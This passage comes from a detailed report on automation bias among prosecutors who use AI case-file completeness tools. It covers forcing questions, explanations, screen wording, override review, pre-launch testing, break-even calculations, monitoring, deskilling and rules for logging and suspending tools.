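| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The measures prevented some of the harm, but people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. When the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing measure. By a rough calculation from the averages, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any tool that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. An office might still accept this loss of accuracy for essential evidence, where one missed gap can do more harm than several unnecessary queries.

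Users found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so an office that relied on a satisfaction survey could choose the wrong design. Their dislike fits an analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A 30-second delay on each of twelve checks also adds six minutes to a file, or 100 hours to 1,000 files.

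Recent work suggests that how much people over-rely on AI depends partly on what they are asked to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Combining the two exercises brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it worked less well.

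Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people still tended to follow wrong advice after answering reflective questions. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing measures worsened automation bias. However, *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

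Because the findings on forcing are so mixed, an office should use it sparingly and ask questions that a prosecutor can answer only by examining the evidence. A prosecutor can say yes to "Have you checked the recording?" without watching it, but would have to watch it to answer "What time does the clock show when the man picks up the bag?" This works only if the officer's summary, which contains the counter times, is not yet on the screen. One or two such questions per file are probably enough, and if there were twelve, prosecutors would soon look for ways around them.

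### Reasons, citations and highlights

Written explanations, which suppliers often offer as a remedy for automation bias, can make it worse. They give a prosecutor more to read but not necessarily anything to check. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested AI advice on tutoring decisions, found that written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting within the text did not.

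*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, that help explain the difference. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to the line where the owner says the rucksack was hers meets that condition, but to check an essay on why the identification evidence is strong, the prosecutor has to weigh the same evidence anyway.

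Highlighting can save a lot of time. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study in which 206 American law students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither.

Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those without AI, a saving of about 30%. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both highlighting and the summary took longer than those with highlighting alone, although this difference is less certain.

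However, two attorneys had approved every summary used in the experiment, and the highlighting came from the same model. The trial therefore cannot show what happens when the AI highlights the wrong passage. In a parallel study, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not draw reading time away from the rest of the document. But a prosecutor with 40 files waiting might read less of the unmarked text than a student in an experiment, and might miss a detail there, such as the beard.

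Four of the legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) preferred AI summaries to a display that emphasised key words in the original, partly because summaries are easier for people who might otherwise avoid reading. That is an argument against using summaries for charging decisions, where the prosecutor should read the file itself.

### A warning about the AI's own bias

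An explanation can also warn users about the tool. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans with no expert training to decide whether to grant parole, using altered records of real defendants. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and half the recommendations were wrong.

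They measured automation bias as the share of decisions that agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement alone is a poor measure of over-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also warns.

In this experiment, simple algebra can separate the responses to right advice from those to wrong advice, because half of the advice was wrong and each decision had only two options:

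Agreement with right advice = agreement + accuracy − 50%

Agreement with wrong advice = agreement − accuracy + 50%

Accuracy was 59.4% without the chart and 59.8% with it. People working alone were right 60.2% of the time, which gives the first column.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Wrong when the advice was wrong | 40% | 49% | 47% |

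Correct advice raised the accuracy of decisions by about eight points and wrong advice lowered it by about nine, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The agreement rate did not reveal either effect, and the chart did little to change them.

The title's claim about fairness is also doubtful. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But such gaps shrink as people make more decisions, because chance matters less. People who were right 60% of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but going by these figures, that imbalance could explain most of the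 fall in the gap.

The chart also made the system harder to use. The AI with the chart scored 65 out of 100 for usability, compared with 73 for the AI without the chart and 76 for no AI.

### What the screen should say

Researchers have tested the wording of completeness checks much less than they have tested explanations, so the changes below are based mainly on reasoning from how the tools fail.

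| Avoid | Show instead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Video missing" | "No video found in the 14 attachments searched" | Reasoned: the search may have failed |
| A green tick | "File found by name; contents not checked" | Reasoned: a tick can look like approval of the evidence |
| Silence about limits | "Not checked: time of recording, image quality" | Reasoned, with support from forensic practice |
| "92% complete" | A list of essential items not found | Arithmetic: an average can hide a fatal gap; experiments on anchoring give indirect support |

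According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Canadian guidance requires forensic psychiatrists to document omissions and disclose the limits of their reports, and American guidance tells them to separate verified from unverified information. A prosecutor needs to know what the program did not check, just as a court needs to know what an expert did not examine.

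Prosecutors will skip a list of unchecked matters if the same twelve lines appear on every file. The tool should name the two or three most relevant to the offence and defence in the case, and keep the full list one click away.

Some designers add a confidence figure. In *Engaging with AI*, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but a similar figure made no significant difference in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. For a case file, a notice such as "1 attachment could not be opened" is more useful than "81% confident".

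### Recording decisions and reviewing overrides

The office should keep the prosecutor's first note, the software's exact output, the final decision and the reason for any change of mind. It should ask for the same amount of writing whether the prosecutor accepts or rejects the result. Beck and colleagues found that people disagreed with an AI less often when disagreeing meant extra typing, and a text box that appears only after an override would discourage disagreement in the same way.

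The review has to include a random sample of files where the prosecutor and the tool agreed, as well as overrides. Supervisors naturally look at overrides first because the disagreement is visible, but a supervisor who reads only those will never see the files in which the prosecutor followed wrong advice, which is where automation bias does harm. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates "corrective" overrides, in which a person rejects wrong advice, from "detrimental" ones, in which the person rejects right advice, and both are worth finding.

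The reviewer should read the evidence before seeing either the tool's result or the colleague's decision. In Skitka's study, pairs of students monitoring the same aid together caught no more of its errors than students working alone. An independent second reading might catch more errors, although no experiment on case files has tested this. The reviewer should not be someone who sets the prosecutor's targets or decides on their promotion. Otherwise, prosecutors may learn to agree with the tool because agreement is easier to defend.

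### Training, responsibility and time

Training is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course and were still misled. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes training by observation that reduced cognitive biases, but the training led people to take more advice, which would not help prosecutors reject a wrong tick.

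The law students who tested the Default Assistant practised on acceptable and defective files during their training. Both groups received this training, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed. It is still a sensible model, and an office could add real examples of its own tool's mistakes, such as accepting a video from the wrong hour, so that prosecutors know these errors can happen.

Making prosecutors responsible for the outcome may not make them check more effectively. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions with higher stakes. They also followed wrong advice more often, though that difference was not statistically significant. But in an earlier experiment by Skitka and her colleagues (2000), students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. An office would therefore do better to ask prosecutors how they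 checked the essential evidence than to warn them that mistakes will have consequences.

A review procedure works only if prosecutors have time to follow it. Los Angeles court staff spent about four minutes on a file that took the auditing students 14 minutes. If a prosecution office halves the time per file as soon as it introduces a tool, it may remove the minutes in which prosecutors would have checked the output. Managers should measure how long the essential reading takes before deciding how many files a person can handle in a day.

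### What the defence should see

A defence lawyer who sees "1 attachment could not be opened" might find evidence that neither side has examined. The list of unchecked items may be more useful to the defence than the results, because it shows where the prosecution went ahead without anyone having looked.

A tool's output might occasionally count as exculpatory material, which the prosecution must disclose. For example, if the tool flagged the note comparing the witnesses' descriptions as missing and the prosecutor charged anyway, the defence would want to know. Prosecutors could reasonably object to disclosing their working notes as well, because they would then write less candidly and the office would lose its best record of their independent judgement.

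A workable compromise would be to give the defence the factual output and the list of what the tool did not check, and to keep the prosecutor's notes for internal review unless the law requires disclosure. This is only a proposal. Wu and Lin go further and suggest that the defence should have the same tools, which would let a defence lawyer use them to check a file the prosecution considers complete.

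### Whether human oversight can bear the weight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that any such procedure is enough. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that human oversight makes it easier for agencies to justify using faulty tools. A prosecutor who signs every file can take the blame for errors that the software's design made likely.

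The experiments give him considerable support. When the AI was wrong about a meal, Buçinca's participants did worse than people who had no AI, even with forcing measures. Agudo and colleagues add that an overseer needs skill, motivation, time and enough understanding of the system to disagree with its output. Few offices can guarantee all of these when they are busy.

But his objection applies more strongly to predictions about people than to reports that a prosecutor can check in the file. The law students corrected most of the Default Assistant's mistakes. Decision-makers are also fallible without the software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which unaided judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and bias against outsiders, and the triage staff in England and Wales passed 32 deficient files when checking by hand.

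These replies justify a narrow tool whose outputs people can check, but not a rating of a case's strength that a person signs off on. Green does not propose removing people from decisions. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and he would open that evidence to public review. An office that adopted all the measures in this section without testing them on its own staff would not meet his standard.

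### The rucksack file from start to finish

The police have added a recording to the rucksack file and are ready to resubmit it. Before they do, the tool displays "No schedule of unused material found in the 14 attachments searched". The officer realises she saved the schedule in another folder and adds it, which takes her two minutes and may have avoided an action plan.

When the prosecutor opens the file, the screen shows where each document is, but not yet the results for the essential evidence. She reads the interview, in which the suspect says he was across town, and types, "Issue is identity. Depends on recording and descriptions." The owner's statement puts the theft between one o'clock and a quarter past. The waiter describes a man with a beard, and she notes that the suspect was clean-shaven when the police arrested him that evening.

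Before the prosecutor can see the tool's result for the recording, she has to enter the time shown on the camera's clock when the man picks up the rucksack. She watches the extract. It shows the right café and door, but nobody touches a rucksack, and the clock runs from 14:00 to 14:20. The camera's clock could be an hour fast, but the theft should still appear. She enters "Theft not shown".

The tool now shows its result: "Exhibit 2: present, matched by file name. Not checked: time of recording, contents." It has marked the recording as present although the police attached footage from the wrong hour. If the prosecutor had seen this result first, she might have moved on to the officer's summary. The officer wrote that summary from the correct footage, so it describes the theft accurately and would have given her no reason to suspect the video.

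The tool also flags something she missed: "No record of an identification procedure found, and no reason recorded for not holding one." She searches the interview record and the officer's notes, agrees with the flag, and gives her reason in the same box she would have used to reject it. The review has taken her 25 minutes, compared with about three if she had accepted the results without opening anything.

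In her action plan, the prosecutor asks for the correct extract, the missing identification record and any inquiries into the suspect's account. Five weeks later, the police send footage of a bearded man taking the rucksack at 13:08. They also send a recording from a bus across town that shows the suspect, clean-shaven, at 13:10. The prosecutor decides not to charge the suspect.

The file later turns up in the reviewer's random sample. In her first note she wrote "Theft not shown", but the tool had logged the video as "present". She asks the developers to compare each recording's clock with the time of the offence, and to find out how many other files the tool has passed with the wrong hour of video.

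## Testing the tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

The tool passed a video from the wrong hour, and the reviewer found out only because a random sample happened to include the rucksack file. She can't tell from one file how often this happens. A test before launch might have exposed the fault if someone had thought to include a similar video.

An office should first run the tool by itself on files with known answers. If the results are good, it can compare prosecutors who have the tool with prosecutors who don't, and only then try it on a limited number of live cases.

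### Why old decisions make a poor answer key

Testing the tool requires correct answers to compare its output with, and the easiest source is the office's own past decisions. These are misleading if past reviewers missed defects. The Los Angeles court granted all 92 requests in one random sample, although six had major defects. Measured against the court's decisions, a program that approved every request would have scored 100%, while one that flagged only the six defective requests would have scored 93%, because those flags would have counted as false alarms. Worledge and colleagues therefore had law students relabel the files.

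The same problem would arise in England and Wales. In the inspectors' sample, triage staff made the right decision on 66 of 101 files. A perfect completeness check would therefore match the triage decision on only 65% of files, and a supplier who adjusted it to match more often would be training it to pass deficient files.

Two experienced people who each spend 20 minutes on 300 files will need 200 hours to produce fresh answers, before anyone settles their disagreements. They should not see the tool's output while they read. The office also has to keep the test files away from the developers, because a tool adjusted until it gets 20 files right will do well on those 20 whether or not it does well on others. Worledge and colleagues developed their assistant on 20 files and kept the other 168 for evaluation.

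Closed cases are good test material because the tool's errors can do no harm there. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a tool that wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman said on the body-camera footage that there had been no threats. Police caught the error while trying the tool on an old case. A prosecution office could start with cases in which a gap was discovered only at court.

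### How a useless tool can score 95%

In the earlier example of 1,000 files, 50 of them defective, the check was 90% accurate. A broken program that never flags a file would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 950 sound files.

Similarly, in the Los Angeles trial, two of the seven requirements had no defects in any of the test files. The Default Assistant scored 96% and 98% on them, but a program that always printed "satisfied" would have scored 100%. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the assistant would detect a missing sworn declaration.

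A useful test needs many defective files. If a tool flags 45 of 50 defective files, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If it flags 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. At a defect rate of 5%, an office would need about 4,000 randomly chosen files to get 200 defective ones, so it makes sense to seek out defective files. Deleting documents from sound files is quicker but makes the test too easy. The set should include defects that are hard to detect, such as a blank page with the right file name or a recording from the wrong hour.

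A set like this measures sensitivity well, but a smaller share of the tool's flags will be correct in real work, where fewer files are defective.

### When a tool leaves an office worse off

Most AI products for the police use the same few underlying models. In the speech *Policing Minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the minister said it would be pointless for each force to check them separately, so PoliceAI will check them for accuracy and bias once for all forces in England and Wales. This is a sensible way to do the first stage, but it can't replace the second, as a simple calculation shows.

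Suppose 50 files have defects and prosecutors find 70% of them without a tool. With a tool, they confirm 95% of the defects it flags but find only 20% of those it misses.

| | No tool | Tool flags 90% | Tool flags 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects flagged | – | 45 | 30 |
| Flagged defects confirmed | – | 42.75 | 28.5 |
| Unflagged defects found | – | 1 | 4 |
| Total found | 35 | about 44 | about 33 |

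Prosecutors find about nine more defects with the better tool than with no tool. With the weaker tool, they find about two fewer than with no tool, even though it correctly flags 30 defects and they confirm nearly all of them. This is because they check less carefully for the 20 defects it doesn't flag, and the extra defects they miss outnumber the extra ones they find because of the flags.

To find the break-even point, let u be the share of defects that prosecutors find alone, c the share of flagged defects they confirm, and m the share of unflagged defects they find. A tool that flags a share s of the defects breaks even when:

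c × s + m × (1 − s) = u

s = (u − m) ÷ (c − m) = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 67%

The answer changes a great deal with the prosecutors' behaviour.

| Change to the example | Share of defects the tool must flag to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Prosecutors alone find 50% | 40% |
| Prosecutors alone find 85% | 87% |
| Prosecutors confirm only 80% of flagged defects | 83% |
| Prosecutors find only 5% of unflagged defects | 72% |

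A tool that flags 75% of defects would help an office whose staff find half of them without it, but harm one whose staff find 85%. PoliceAI could not find out which kind of office was buying the tool by testing the software alone, because u, c and m all describe the office's staff.

The calculation treats every defect as equally serious. Like the estimate from the prescribing experiment, it assumes that m stays the same whichever tool people use.

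### Comparing people with and without the tool

To measure u, c and m, an office can randomly assign prosecutors to review the same files with or without the tool. Both groups need the same checklist and the same time per file, which should match the time they get on a working day. The screen should show results in the order the office plans to use.

Such a trial would have to be very large if it used realistic defect rates. If 5% of files are defective and the tool misses a tenth of them, 1,000 reviews will include only five unflagged defects, and an office would need 10,000 to see 50. The trial therefore has to contain far more defects than normal work. Participants will soon notice this and look harder, so the result for m will probably be too optimistic.

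### Measuring reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. One way to measure this is to record each person's judgement before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the person and the tool disagree at first and one of them is right.

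| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns the counts into two rates:

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

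Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

The over-reliance rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Appropriate reliance means that both rates are high.

In the earlier example, the tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 files, and prosecutors give up 14 of their 40 correct judgements on those files. They keep the other 26, so relative self-reliance is 65%. If they misjudge 100 of the other 950 files at first and correct 80 of those after seeing the tool's advice, relative AI reliance is 80%. Accuracy across all 1,000 files rises from 89.0% to 95.6%, which a manager would see as a clear success, even though prosecutors gave up about a third of the correct judgements that the tool contradicted.

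Many researchers report a single "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people who first disagreed with the tool then adopt its answer. In this example it is 94 out of 140, or 67%, which combines 80 good changes with 14 bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately for this reason.

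Since judging first can itself change how people respond to advice, an office that shows the tick first should compare two groups instead, using only the items on which the tool was wrong:

Over-reliance rate ≈ (share right without the tool − share right with it) ÷ share right without the tool

If 80% are right without the tool and 52% with it, the rate is again 35%.

Four other measures cover the rest of the work:

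Omission error rate = unflagged defects that prosecutors miss ÷ all unflagged defects

Detection in unflagged files = unflagged defects that prosecutors find ÷ all unflagged defects

Commission error rate = wrong flags that prosecutors act on ÷ all wrong flags

Time per file = all prosecutor time, including time spent on wrong flags and returned files ÷ files decided

In the break-even example, prosecutors miss 80% of the defects that the tool doesn't flag. Without the tool, they would miss 30% of defects, so automation bias accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 80% miss rate if the unflagged defects are no harder to find than the others.

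Fradella and White report that studies of AI-written police reports found no time saving, and that the reports could contain errors even after officers had reviewed them. A case-file tool may not save time either, though managers tend to assume it does. It could shorten each review but send more files back to the police, so an office should record the number of days from first submission to decision as well as the time spent on each review.

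### A limited trial on live cases

The safest way to begin is to run the tool on every new file without showing the results to anyone handling the case. The office then compares the results with what prosecutors find and what later goes wrong at court. This shows how well the tool works on current files without affecting anyone's case.

The office can then show the results to some prosecutors and not others, as researchers did with judges and risk scores in Utah. Deciding at random for each file whether to show them is simple, but a prosecutor who gets used to seeing the tool's ticks on some files may read the others differently. Assigning whole teams avoids this, though with only a few teams, differences between them could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Either way, someone outside the trial should read a sample of files from both groups. The office also has to watch its total output,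 as in the planned Zacatecas trial, because staff may neglect one group of cases to deal with the other.

A trial should be able to end with a decision not to adopt the tool. The Home Office aims to extend PoliceAI's summarising tools to every force in 2027, which puts pressure on everyone involved to find that the pilot worked. An office can guard against this pressure by writing down, before the trial starts, which results would stop it from adopting the tool.

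### Reading the files that the tool passed

After launch, the office should regularly draw a random sample of unflagged files for blind review, and mix in a few flagged ones so that the reviewer can't guess the tool's result.

If the reviewer finds no defects in n files, the true defect rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is about 3% for 100 files and 1% for 300. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 300 files takes 100 hours, or about eight hours a month over a year.

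To estimate how many defects the tool has missed, the office scales up the sample:

Missed defects ≈ defects in the sample ÷ files in the sample × all unflagged files

Suppose the tool passed 9,000 files in a year, and the reviewer finds four defective files in a sample of 300 of them. That suggests about 120 defective files among those the tool passed. If it correctly flagged another 480, it caught 480 out of 600, or 80%. But because four is a small number, the true total among the passed files could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 300. The tool's sensitivity could then be as high as 94% or as low as 61%, which is below the break-even point in the first example. Sampling more heavily from serious offences and from police forces new to the tool would focus the reviewer's time where a miss does most harm, but the office would need to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates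 the total.

The reviewer should also record whether the prosecutor had caught each defect. Over time, this gives an omission error rate from real work.

### Planted errors

Real defects that the tool fails to flag are so rare that an office may wait years to learn whether its prosecutors still notice them. The office can find out sooner by planting defects, for example by giving prosecutors a file in which the tool has checked off a video that covers the wrong hour.

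Nobody should plant errors in a live case. The person who planted the error might be off sick on the day the prosecutor charges, and when a suspect is in custody the decision is due within three hours, which leaves little time for anyone else to correct it. The file would also contain a result that the office knew to be false, and a defence lawyer who found out could reasonably ask what else was false. The prosecutor would not know about the planted error, whereas the Utah judges without a score knew that they had none.

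An office can plant errors in copies of closed cases or in invented files that enter the normal queue. A supervisor removes the invented files before anything is sent outside the office. Invented files are the better test because prosecutors don't know they are being tested, but each one takes time away from real cases. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

If prosecutors catch eight of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. One round of tests is therefore too imprecise to judge an office, let alone one person, and using the results for discipline would be unfair and unhelpful. The tests are better suited to comparing two screen designs over many months.

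### What override rates can show

The rate at which prosecutors override the tool is easy to misread, although it takes little effort to collect. If it falls from 6% to 2%, the tool may have improved, the police may be sending better files, or prosecutors may have stopped checking the tool's output. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations, because prosecutors who catch as many of them as before are probably still checking.

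The override rate is more useful when combined with the blind sample. Suppose the sample suggests that 3% of the tool's results are wrong, while prosecutors override 1% of results. Even if every override was correct, prosecutors failed to override at least two thirds of the wrong results.

A sudden rise in flags under a single rule often has a mundane cause, such as a new form or a change in how a police force names its files.

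### Differences between groups and offences

A tool can perform well on average and still do poorly on one kind of case. For example, a tool that flags 380 of 400 defective theft files and 36 of 60 defective rape files catches 90% of defective files overall, but only 60% of those in rape cases.

The office should compare how often the tool misses defects and raises wrong flags by offence, police force, language and the suspect's and victim's backgrounds. If the tool often fails to recognise interviews held through an interpreter, for example, it will report them missing, and the suspects in those cases will wait longer for a decision.

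Finding no significant difference between groups doesn't prove that they are equal, since a small test could miss a large gap. Worledge and colleagues swapped defendants' names and used a stricter method, which tests whether any gap is smaller than a chosen limit. They could rule out average gaps of more than two percentage points. They tested only the assistant, but an office also needs to know whether prosecutors dismiss its flags more readily for some suspects than for others.

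### When the law, the forms or the model changes

A tool can become inaccurate when the rules it checks against change, even if the software stays the same. In the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the British government agreed to change the disclosure code so that officers do not have to review every item by hand in every case. After that change, a tool that checks whether an officer has confirmed reading everything would raise false alerts on many large files.

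The office should keep a fixed set of test files with known answers and run the tool on them whenever the law, a form or the underlying model changes. It should update the answers whenever the rules change. Suppliers sometimes replace a model to cut costs or because its maker has withdrawn it, so the contract should require them to give notice. The rucksack file, with its video from the wrong hour, should be a permanent part of the test set.

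### Do people lose the skill?

Prosecutors who stop looking for gaps may get worse at finding them, a problem researchers call deskilling. This would matter most when the tool fails. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. But the researchers did not randomise the study, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

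A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
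|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI differed significantly from those before it, but the trial offers limited reassurance. By a rough calculation from the published range, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, almost as large a drop as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

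Pedersen and colleagues found that inexperienced doctors did better with AI but, after adjusting for differences between patients, found no lasting gain once the AI was removed. A newly qualified prosecutor might likewise find more gaps in case files with a tool without learning to find them alone.

Whether prosecutors lose skill is therefore an open question that each office can study. An office can keep the tool switched off for one randomly chosen file in 20 and have a blind reviewer check some of those files to see whether unaided detection is falling. This will also give the office a current figure for u, which it needs to work out the break-even point.

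### What to log

Thorne lists questions that a defence lawyer may ask about AI in a criminal case. They make a good specification for the log.

| Question | What the office needs to keep |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI? | The versions of the tool, the model and the rules, with dates |
| What went in? | A list of the documents in the file at that moment, and every instruction to the model |
| What came out? | The exact message on the screen, and anything the program could not open |
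| Did anyone check it against the evidence? | The prosecutor's first note, the documents they opened and the final decision |
| Did anyone change it? | Each edit, with a name and time |

The instructions given to a tool may matter as much as its output. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe the case of Jerome Gibson, who challenged his 44-month prison sentence. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The officer's instructions revealed this purpose, but a log of the output alone might have looked harmless because the statement drew on things the victim had said.

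Offices may need these logs years later, so they should keep them for at least as long as someone could appeal. According to Thorne, several rape convictions are under review after allegations that a Derbyshire detective told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. The investigation continues, and nobody has been charged. *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that the CPS is working with defence lawyers and courts on cases that may be affected.

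### What the defence may need to know about testing

To judge how far to trust the tool's output for a file, a defence lawyer needs the test results for the version of the tool used and the type of offence, especially the share of defects the tool misses.

The British government has moved some way towards this for disclosure technology. In Crown Court cases, prosecutors prepare a Disclosure Management Document, which explains how they are handling unused material. The independent review proposed that this document list the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality, and the Home Office accepts in principle that it should include more detail. The government is also exploring a pilot for the most complex cases. Under the review's proposal, prosecutors in those cases would tell the court exactly how they had set up their software, and the judge would oversee whether the defence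 could have access to it.

The review also recommended that an officer certify in each case that the technology was correctly configured and competently operated. Police and prosecutors objected, and the government prefers assurance by the whole organisation. The objection is reasonable, because an individual officer can hardly vouch for a language model. But organisational assurance wouldn't reveal that someone had chosen the wrong settings in a particular case, whereas a log could.

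If an audit uncovers a systematic fault, such as the unchecked video clocks, the office has to trace every file the tool passed in the same way. It should tell the defence in every case where the fault could have mattered, including those that ended in conviction.

### Rules for buying and evaluating tools in 2026

The United Kingdom has no express statutory rules on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*. General laws on police evidence, equality and data protection may apply, and official bodies have issued guidance. The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* calls for "a robust assessment of algorithms before use". The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* advises forces on selecting, testing and introducing tools.

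Much of the detail is still to come. In July 2026 the Home Office promised a forum to agree measures of accuracy, security and value for money, with one group for law enforcement and another that includes judges and defence lawyers. It also promised a cross-agency protocol for testing, record-keeping and monitoring for bias. Police and the CPS already have a joint procedure for using AI in investigations. The forum could do much good by requiring suppliers to report the defects their tools miss and the results with real users, as well as accuracy.

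*Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports on a study that found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales, and a widening gap between ambition and accountability.

Public records of these tools are useful but can present human review as effective without showing that it is. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, an official record of software that drafts letters, describes a full human review "ensuring accuracy and quality". That may be good enough for letters, but a case-file tool needs a trial with people to test whether their review ensures accuracy.

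The government also wants a new National Police Service to buy technology once for all forces. A national buyer has more power than a single force to insist on good terms. These should include the buyer's right to run its own test files and publish the results, a full export of the logs, and a way to switch off one check without losing the others. But a fault in a national product would affect every force at once.

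### When to suspend a tool

According to International Business Times UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, several forces had begun using commercial tools that no one had finished assessing when Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, ordered the pause described earlier. Murray said that technology in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That standard is a clear signal to slow down, but an office can't compare a tool's test results with it.

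An office should set limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool, and give a named person the power to enforce them. The following limits are proposals that each office would need to adjust to its own results.

| Finding | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| A prosecutor charges someone after the tool wrongly passed an essential item | That check, at once, while the office traces similar files |
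| The tool's estimated sensitivity falls below the break-even point | The check for that type of offence |
| Prosecutors with the tool catch far fewer planted errors than those without it | The ticks, while the flags stay on |
| The law, a form or the model changes before anyone has rerun the tests | Every check that the change could affect |
| The logs are incomplete | The whole tool |

If a reviewer reads 25 unflagged files a month, finding one defect gives a monthly rate of 4%, which may be chance in such a small sample. Rates are more reliable over a year, but a single serious failure should prompt action the day someone discovers it.

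Suspending a tool also does harm if the office can no longer manage without it. Prosecutors may be out of practice at checking files themselves, and managers may have cut posts because they expected the tool to save time. The office therefore needs to keep an up-to-date manual checklist and enough staff to use it.
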